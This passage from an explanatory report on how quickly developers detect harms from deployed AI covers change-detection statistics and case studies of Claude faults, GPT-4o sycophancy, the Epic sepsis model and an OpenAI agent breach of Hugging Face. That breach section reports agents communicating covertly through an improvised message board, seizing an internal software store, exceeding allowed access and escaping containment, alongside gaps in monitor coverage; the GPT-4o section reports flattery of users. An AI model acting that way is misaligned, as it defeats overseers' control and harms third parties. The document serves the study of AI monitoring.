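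The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate when false alarms are extremely rare. It slightly underestimates the delay for the doubling with full reporting, because counts come in whole weeks and the sum usually overshoots the threshold. It greatly overestimates the delay for slow changes. With a threshold of 6.25, a CUSUM tuned to a 20% rise from 10 reports a week would give a false alarm only about once every 110 years. A developer that accepts one false alarm every ten years can lower the threshold, and the last column estimates the resulting delay. This reduces the six-year delay to about 20 months, which is still more than four times as long as with full reporting.

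Accepting many more false alarms shortens the delay only moderately, because the delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$. By the formula, allowing one false alarm a year instead of one in ten years shortens the delay by 37%, while raising the reporting share from one in ten to two in ten halves it. For a developer with few reports, an easier complaint form may therefore shorten the delay more than a better algorithm would.

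### Outcomes that arrive late

The calculation also assumes that each week's count is complete when the week ends. If reports arrive late, the monitor has to wait for them or use a nowcast, an estimate of the full count based on the reports received so far. A nowcast corrects the undercount on average but adds uncertainty.

With many AI systems, nobody knows at first whether an output was wrong. A bank learns that it misjudged a borrower only when the loan goes unpaid. Machine-learning researchers call the true outcome a label. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated late labels for a model that predicts which technology workers will seek mental health treatment. They weakened the link between one survey answer and treatment over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. They set an alarm to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that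 are correct, fell by more than five percentage points.

With instant labels, the alarm came at step 6, after about 10 days. With labels a week late, it came at step 10. With labels a month late, it never came within the simulation, but only because a delay of 18 steps moves it from step 6 to step 24. The alarm rule was also crude. Precision recovered enough at step 7 to switch the alarm off, and Lafrance and colleagues did not set the threshold to achieve a chosen false alarm rate. Detectors that monitored only the model's inputs gave no reliable warning, because the inputs had not changed.

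Late labels can bias the estimated error rate as well as delay the alarm. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that an estimate from the labels received so far is biased if the delay is related to the outcome or the model, and only out of date if it isn't. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people that their symptoms are harmless, and it is wrong about 10 of them. After a month, all 10 have learned of the mistake, but only 30 of the other 90 have had their symptoms confirmed as harmless. The error rate then looks like 10 in 40, or 25%, although the true rate is 10%. If bad outcomes take longer to appear than good ones, the system looks safer than it is.

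Labels can also be scarce because checking is expensive. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that a monitor that chooses what to check using only the results of earlier checks pays an extra delay in Lorden's worst case. If it can afford to check a fraction $b$ of outputs, the delay is at least

$$\frac{\ln A}{h} + \frac{1}{b}$$

to first order, where $A$ sets how rare false alarms must be and $h$ is the information in one check. A developer that reviews one answer in 500 therefore adds at least 500 answers to the delay, because a change can begin just after a check.

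The monitor sees the inputs without using any checks, so it can also watch them and start checking everything when they look unusual. Cao tested this on synthetic data in which the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, past a limit of 10%. The rule that watched inputs took about 1,300 rounds to raise an alarm, however small the budget for checks. (The first-order formula gives about 2,000, again an overestimate.) The fastest of 12 rules that ignored the inputs took 4,692 rounds with the largest budget and 20,601 with the smallest.

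But a rule that relies on inputs misses changes in the errors when the inputs stay the same. In a test on commuting data with the smallest budget, it failed to detect any of 500 such changes within 200,000 rounds, while a rule based on past labels missed two and a hybrid of the two rules missed 49. The input-based rule also requests labels unnecessarily when a change is harmless. An income model trained on Californians made fewer errors in Washington, DC than in California, yet the unfamiliar inputs led the rule to request more than 99% of the labels in DC.

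### A baseline that moves

CUSUM compares each count with the count expected in normal conditions, which should scale with the number of conversations. If a normal week brings 10 reports, a week with 20% more conversations should bring 12. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the report rate would then add $0.693x - 12$ to its running total instead of $0.693x - 10$, where $x$ is the number of reports that week.

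Changes in exposure explain only part of the change in recorded harm. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its partners were developing weekly tests for vaccine safety, they tried the method on vaccines whose risks they already knew. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the older of two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The raw data showed that recorded seizure rates had been rising strongly, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data.

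A language model's baseline performance can be unstable within a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested standard detectors on long dialogues and found that the models' performance declined from the first turn, even in dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. With the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of changes within 33 turns.

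A new model version usually brings a new baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when an alarm signals a real change, guarantees based on the old data may have to be suspended until someone rebuilds them. The monitor is then least able to detect a second change just after the first.

### Many subgroups at once

Harm may rise for only some users, such as people who write in one language. Suppose the 10 weekly reports come equally from ten groups, and harm doubles in one of them. The total rises only from 10 to 11. The first-order formula gives a detection time of about 129 weeks for a CUSUM on the total, compared with about 16 weeks for one on the affected group alone.

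However, ten separate alarms that each give one false alarm in ten years will together give one a year. To keep the overall rate at one in ten years, a developer can allow each group's alarm only one false alarm in a hundred years. That raises the threshold from 6.25 to 8.56 and the delay from 16 weeks to 22, which is still much shorter than 129 weeks. If harm doubles in every group, though, an alarm on the total detects it in under two weeks. A developer can run both kinds of alarm by raising the thresholds slightly.

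*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compared such options in simulations of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It corrected for doctors acting on the predictions and found that neither the overall measure nor the subgroup measure was always faster. Which one was faster depended on how widely the model had got worse and whether the affected patients matched a group chosen in advance. The most sensitive option was to test for overconfident predictions in any of the groups, but this could also react to a small flaw that the model had always had.

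With thousands of data series, even well-set thresholds can produce more alarms than anyone can read. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a US group that monitors up to five million public health data points a day. Its threshold alarms went off tens of thousands of times a day, so reviewers stopped using them and looked at whatever they had heard about in the news. The group switched to ranking the data points by how unusual they were, and reviewers became 54 times as efficient. Reviewers can start at the top of the ranking, but they still have to judge whether even the top item needs action.

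### Repeated looks and vaccine safety

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every week on accumulating data makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14% after five tests and 25% after 20. A false alarm is certain if the testing continues long enough.

Vaccine researchers have dealt with this for two decades. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC runs with several health care organisations, adopted rapid cycle analysis in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Researchers test health records for harm every week or so after a vaccine's release instead of waiting for a full study. The usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. If $\mu$ is the number of cases expected so far and $x$ the larger number observed, the test statistic is

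$$x \ln\frac{x}{\mu} - (x - \mu)$$

With 5 seizures expected and 13 observed, the log-likelihood ratio is 4.4. The researchers calculate the threshold for a signal before the study starts, so that the chance of ever crossing it by luck is 5% over the whole planned period. For a small study the threshold is about 3.5, so 13 seizures would be a signal.

Many such studies use alpha spending, a plan for how much of the 5% to use at each look. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that the amount depends on the share of the expected information collected so far. Under a proportional plan, researchers could use 1.25 percentage points once they had a quarter of it. The same article recommends following up a signal with a large cohort study, because early samples are usually too small to rule out other differences between the people compared.

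*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test in which Brown and colleagues applied MaxSPRT to six years of records from about eight million insured people. It detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs used as negative controls. Researchers in South Korea used MaxSPRT to test COVID-19 vaccines monthly, comparing illness after vaccination with earlier background rates (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*).

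MaxSPRT suits a new vaccine because any harm begins with the first doses. It also suits a new model version that is more dangerous from its release. It is less suited to a later change because it averages over everything since the start. If reports double after two normal years at 10 a week, MaxSPRT takes nine or ten weeks to raise an alarm, compared with about two for CUSUM.

Both the thresholds and the spending plan assume that old data don't change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the anchoring assumption. If a test in March used 12 cases and late records raise the March count to 15, the researchers have already used part of their 5% on an incomplete count. The full count might have produced a signal in March. AI incident counts change more than most health records, so anyone who borrows these tests should save a copy of the data used in each one.

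### Anytime-valid tests

With newer methods, a monitor can check the evidence any number of times without scheduling the checks in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes these methods as anytime-valid, meaning their guarantees hold no matter when or why someone decides to stop.

They work like a bet against the claim that the system is safe. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% of a chatbot's answers about medicines to be harmful, and reviewers check answers chosen at random. The monitor starts with one imaginary dollar. It doubles its money after each harmful answer and loses a ninth of it after each harmless one. If exactly 10% of answers are harmful, the average result of each bet is

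$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the monitor can't expect to make money. A theorem then limits the chance that its money ever reaches 20 dollars to one in 20, no matter how long it plays. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

If 20% of answers are harmful, the money grows by about 4.4% per answer on average and reaches 20 dollars after about 67 answers. If 15% are harmful, the same bet takes about 780 answers because the stake is too large. A stake chosen for 15% would take about 245. Since nobody knows the new rate in advance, monitors usually split their money among several bets.

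To detect a change at an unknown date, the monitor can start a new one-dollar bet at every step and add up all the money. If $G_t$ is the factor by which a bet grows or shrinks at step $t$, the total is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\, G_t$$

An alarm that triggers when $M_t \ge 520$ then has a mean time to false alarm of at least 520 steps. The monitor's bets can change as data come in, provided each bet is fixed before the next observation.

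### Trials on AI models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used an anytime-valid method to monitor a small language model that answers exam-style questions. At each step they had one answer with a true label and 15 without. A second AI model graded all of them, and the researchers used the labelled answers to correct its bias. For example, if the grader marks 9% of the labelled answers wrong when 12% actually are, its estimate is 3 percentage points too low. If it marks 8% of all answers wrong, the corrected estimate is therefore 8 + 3 = 11%.

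From step 200, the model received questions it could not answer. Its average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 using true labels and an AI grader, and at about step 530 using true labels alone. A better grader saved more than these 30 or so steps. The alarm still came about 300 steps after the change, partly because an average since the start responds slowly, a weakness MaxSPRT shares.

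*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replayed exam questions to language models, all from the Qwen family. With false alarms capped at 5%, its monitor detected every harmful change within 5,000 queries and gave no alarm for the harmless ones. The monitor did about as well as a CUSUM configured with the new error rate, except when that rate was close to the permitted limit.

The delay formula can also show how much room a detector has to improve. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) looked for the point in a text where a language model starts making things up, allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Each token carried about 3.5 units of information, so the formula gives a minimum delay of ln 100 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Including the missed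 ones raises the delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The delay was longer than the minimum mainly because the detection score captured less than a quarter of the available information.

These trials used simulations or recorded test questions, where the researchers controlled the change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe in actual use, which drafts medical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They tested monitors on its notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. Monitors that learned what to measure as the data came in detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure.

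The update appears to have improved the drafts. The new ones were shorter and better organised, so doctors less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant text. An alarm of this kind shows the hospital that something has changed, but a person still has to find out whether the change is harmful.

### Whether AI harms are too varied to count

One objection is that AI harms are too varied to have a normal rate. A chatbot may give a wrong drug dose, encourage a delusion or reveal a password, and next month it may cause a kind of harm nobody has thought of. A combined total can rise because people have started using the system for something new, and it can hide a serious increase in one kind of harm.

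This is a good objection to a single count of "AI harm", but a developer can count narrower types. Suppose one in 20 of the 10 weekly reports is about a wrong drug dose, and these reports double from one every two weeks to one a week. By the first-order formula, a CUSUM on all reports would take almost ten years to detect the change, while one on dose reports alone would take about 32 weeks. The narrower count also has a clearer exposure, the number of conversations about doses, and reviewers can more easily agree on which reports belong in it.

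However, the developer has to choose the right type in advance. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth, and their results suggest that choosing well is hard. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A fixed monitor that they had set up to detect exactly this was still slow, because the example sentences they gave it represented the topic poorly. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose and revise yes-or-no questions about the reviews.

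An alarm needs very little evidence when the harm almost never happens. Suppose one kind of report normally arrives once every two years, and the developer wants to detect a rise to one a week. Each report adds about 4.6 to the CUSUM, and each week subtracts about 1. Two reports within two weeks are enough to pass the threshold of 6.25, if someone recognises them as the same kind of harm.

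## Why developers miss warnings they already have

A developer can have enough evidence of a problem to pass any sensible threshold and still fail to recognise it. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare breach in its records for 54 days without looking at it, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only when it went back to transcripts that its first search had left out. It is harder to explain why, in other cases, developers carried on for days or weeks after users complained, testers had doubts or an alarm went off.

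### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of this kind. Both describe periods when its Claude models gave worse answers, though neither describes anyone coming to harm. They are still useful because Anthropic dated the start and end of each fault. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

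| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of words | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10–18 |
| Claude reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
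| Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions kept answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These intervals run until the repair, so they somewhat overstate the recognition lag. Anthropic also made the 4 March change deliberately, knowing that Claude would do slightly worse with less reasoning, because long reasoning had made the program look frozen. It spent part of the 34 days making the setting easier to find, hoping that users who wanted more reasoning would switch it back themselves, but most didn't.

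In early August 2025, users began to complain. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If a misrouted request is ten times as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint, total complaints rise by only about 7%. According to the delay formula, a developer that normally receives 1,000 complaints a week could detect this rise in about two and a half weeks, allowing one false alarm in ten years. But the formula assumes that complaints vary only by chance, and in practice they also rise after a new release or a popular post about the product. If complaints often move by 10% from one week to the next, nobody will notice a 7% rise.

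On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Under the same assumption, complaints would have more than doubled. They did jump on 29 August, but the change was routine, and Anthropic had no good way to match online complaints to recent changes in its systems.

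The company's own tests didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that grades only the final answer will pass a model that makes mistakes and then corrects them, but a user who sees those mistakes may well complain. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Looser rules would probably have shortened the search, but they would also have reduced the privacy of users whose conversations had no problems.

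Tests again failed to catch problems in 2026, most clearly the bug of 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later step, so Claude kept working with little memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Users' complaints also differed, with some saying that Claude was forgetful and others that they were using up their allowance too quickly.

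Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality before Anthropic introduced length limits on 16 April. During the investigation, staff removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change at once. The limits lasted only four days, probably because the company was already looking for faults.

Several faults at once are much harder to recognise than one. An investigator will usually look for a change that began when the complaints did and that affects everyone who complains, but with overlapping faults there is no such change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Even a correct repair can seem to have failed if another fault remains. When Anthropic restored the old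 reasoning setting on 7 April, the memory bug remained for another three days, so some users would have kept complaining.

The number of known faults also grew during the 2025 investigation. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live systems. In 2026 it could quickly rule out the service that runs the models, but the faults were in the product built around the models. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get, and plans broader tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

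### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Complaints give a developer something to investigate, but when a fault pleases users, their feedback can hide it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

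OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem, which is quick compared with the Anthropic cases. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have received sycophantic answers in that time.

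OpenAI had received a warning before the release. Some of its expert testers, who spend time with each new model, had reported that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

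A larger trial would probably not have helped, because a model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, however many users take part. OpenAI's trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and in this update the company had also started training the model on those ratings. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

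If OpenAI had held back the update because of the testers' doubts, its recognition lag would have been negative, which Friedman thought was possible for recessions. The company has since decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not drawn attention to this one, which made it harder for users to connect the chatbot's new manner with an update.

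### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had an explicit alarm two weeks before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Days until OpenAI recognised the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board that agents have improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
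| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | Another alert. Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, with a rebuilt store | 13 |
| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in | 4 |
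| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 0 |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The on-call staff who received the 27 June alert correctly worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network, but they judged that the test could continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI itself judges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

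Information also did not reach everyone in the company who needed it. When OpenAI repaired the software store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Under the definition of recognition lag, those sightings count as recognition only if the staff could act on what they saw, and in May they may not have been able to.

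Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker, but within days the agents found another way out. A pause in June followed by the same repairs could have ended the same way. Acting on the May observation might have helped more, because the research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board existed and may have learned to look for such boards.

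There is little outside evidence on these decisions. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It doesn't cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process, so it doesn't assess whether staff should have stopped the test in June.

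OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause an activity if its monitors raise a severe alert and the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the 27 June test, which went on because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The company is also setting out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who has the authority to pause a test.

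### When there are more flags than people can read

A warning may also sit unread because nobody has time to review it. Suppose a developer has 5,000 flagged conversations and its staff can review 50 a week. Clearing the backlog takes 100 weeks, or almost two years, if no new flags arrive. If 25 arrive each week, it takes almost four years, and if 50 arrive, the backlog never shrinks.

Even without a backlog, a team needs some spare capacity. If flags arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ a week, and review times also vary at random around an average that allows $\mu$ reviews a week, the standard queueing formula gives the average time from flag to completed review:

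$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If reviewers can handle 50 flags a week, a flag takes less than a day on average to get through review when 40 arrive each week, but a full week when 49 do. A small rise in harm, or a slightly more sensitive monitor, can therefore greatly lengthen the lag when reviewers are already busy.

In practice, there is far more material than people could read. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compiled figures Anthropic has published about its monitoring of internal AI agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. At that pace, it would take 38 years to read one week's flags. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent over the message board in about five days. At one a minute, someone working 40 hours a week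 would need about 29 weeks to read them.

Anthropic therefore has AI models filter and summarise the flags first. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 flags are serious and the filter forwards 16 of them. That leaves room in the 50 places for only 34 of the 99,980 harmless flags, so the filter has to discard more than 99.9% of them. The 16 serious cases now reach a person within a week, but the other four may never reach one.

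Monitors also can't flag traffic they haven't checked. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of the same name, the monitors checked 100% of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of others.

An empty review queue can also mislead developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety filter that did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the commentary, the setting that disabled the filter also disabled the record of what it would have flagged. For eleven months, reviewers received no flags from this traffic, just as they would have if nobody had misused the models.

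### What AI-assisted triage has changed

The best figures on AI-assisted triage come from OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests. That is about 46 alerts a week, which a small team can read. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others they had not.

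This is good evidence that AI can reduce the reading to a manageable amount. It is weaker evidence about what the monitor misses, because employees report only what they notice, and they and the monitor may both miss a subtle case. The choice of what to monitor also matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research tests, while OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work.

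OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been useful, but faster alerts save time only if someone acts on them, and the alert of 27 June had already come two weeks before the break-in.

Anthropic ran a similar test after its 2026 faults, giving two Claude models the faulty code change and the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. How much time this would have saved in March also depends on how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged. All these results come from the developers and measure which cases a system catches, not how many days it takes off the lag.

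### How clear the warnings were at the time

A warning looks clearer once we know what followed it. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June didn't know about Hugging Face, and they may have seen many similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. Suppose one such alert in 1,000 precedes a breach, and that pausing the test would prevent half of those breaches. Pausing every time is then worthwhile only if a breach is more than 2,000 times as bad as a pause. If one alert in ten precedes a breach, the breach only has to be more than 20 times as bad.

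Which figure is closer depends on what counts as a similar alert. Automated scanning of a network, which set off the alarm on 27 June, may often be harmless. But staff soon knew that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else, which is presumably rarer, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken administrator control of it. The defence that the warning was clear only in hindsight is therefore stronger for the decision in June than for the decision to resume testing on 7 July, although OpenAI had made repairs by then.

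The available counts suggest that most flags are harmless. When Anthropic later searched the contractors' conversations it had kept, it found 62 flagged transcripts that were not from deliberate tests, and none showed worrying misuse. (Finding none among 62 is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%.) OpenAI had 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. Both counts concern different behaviour from the alert in June, so they don't show how often an alert like that is harmless.

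The same question applies to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in the previous year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease would have been a poor reason to block this one. Published cases don't show whether they had, because companies rarely write a postmortem about a doubt that turned out to be unfounded.

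The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks from before the breach had led it to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. This evidence gave developers a reason to take alerts about these models seriously, but they could not use it to tell which alert mattered.

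A fairer test would mix the alerts of May, June and July with others that came to nothing, hide the outcomes, and ask experienced staff which ones justified a pause. If they chose the June alert no more often than the harmless ones, the warning was clear only in hindsight.

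## Harms that first appear outside the developer's data

OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their models' break-ins by searching records they already had. That won't work for every harm. If a hospital's warning software misses an infection and the patient dies, the company that made the software may have no record of the death, and the hospital's record may not mention the software.

A chatbot developer's logs end when the conversation does, so they don't show that someone followed the advice and fell ill a month later. People harmed by an AI system may never complain, because they often don't know that it influenced a decision about them. The evidence usually exists, but it is split between the organisation that knows what the system did and the one that knows what happened to the person.

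### What attribution needs

A hospital can see that more of its patients are dying of infections without knowing whether its software is contributing. If no log links the system to a particular injury, attributing the harm to it requires knowing who used the system and how much, how often the harm happens anyway, and what happened to similar people who didn't use it.

Suppose that 600 of a million chatbot users develop psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, within a year. That number alone shows little, since some people develop psychosis every year. If 500 of a million similar non-users also do, the chatbot may account for the difference:

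$$N(p_1 - p_0) = 1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.0006 - 0.0005) = 100$$

where $N$ is the number of users and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates among users and non-users. Nobody can tell which 100 of the 600 these are, so every single case stays open to dispute even if the total is clear.

The calculation can easily go wrong. If people turn to chatbots because they already feel unwell, users would have had a higher rate even without chatbots, and the estimate is too high. If half of the supposed non-users also use a chatbot, their rate is 550 per million, and the calculation gives only 50 extra cases. Researchers who instead compare this year with an earlier one will attribute the effects of anything else that changed in between to chatbots.

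### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The US company Epic built a model that regularly gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score. Epic's records software covers 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model for three or four years before outsiders published a large test of it. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model was already calculating scores in five Colorado hospitals in June 2017, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to 2018.

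The Colorado evaluation, which an Epic employee co-authored, found the model moderately accurate and better than the hospitals' existing warning score. But it also found that the model's score reached the alert level a median of seven hours after staff first tested the patient's lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. So the first sign that the alerts came too late was available more than two years before the large test.

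*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, while random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

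About 20 months of the lag came after the study admitted its last patient. Analysis, writing and peer review took longer than collecting the data.

One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, so a test that uses them can count an alert as a success even if it came after treatment had started.

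In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the model's AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Like the index of leading indicators, it failed when tested as it would be used in real time.

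These studies show that the model often failed to warn doctors, but not that it injured patients. It could have done so if doctors took the lack of an alert as reassurance or learned to ignore the alerts it gave. The studies didn't measure how often doctors did either.

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This first large independent test across several health systems came out in February 2026, about four years after the new version, so the lag was at least as long as it had been for the old model.

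Health care organisations kept using the old model after the problem was recognised. More than 100 still had it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

Hospitals can't rely on each other's tests of an AI tool, because results vary so much from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original sepsis prediction model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Yet only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for checking them after release, according to a finding cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

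### Models that change the outcomes used to judge them

Even a hospital that checks its model can reach the wrong conclusion, because treatment prompted by a useful warning changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent 30 of those 40 cases.

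| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 | 18 |
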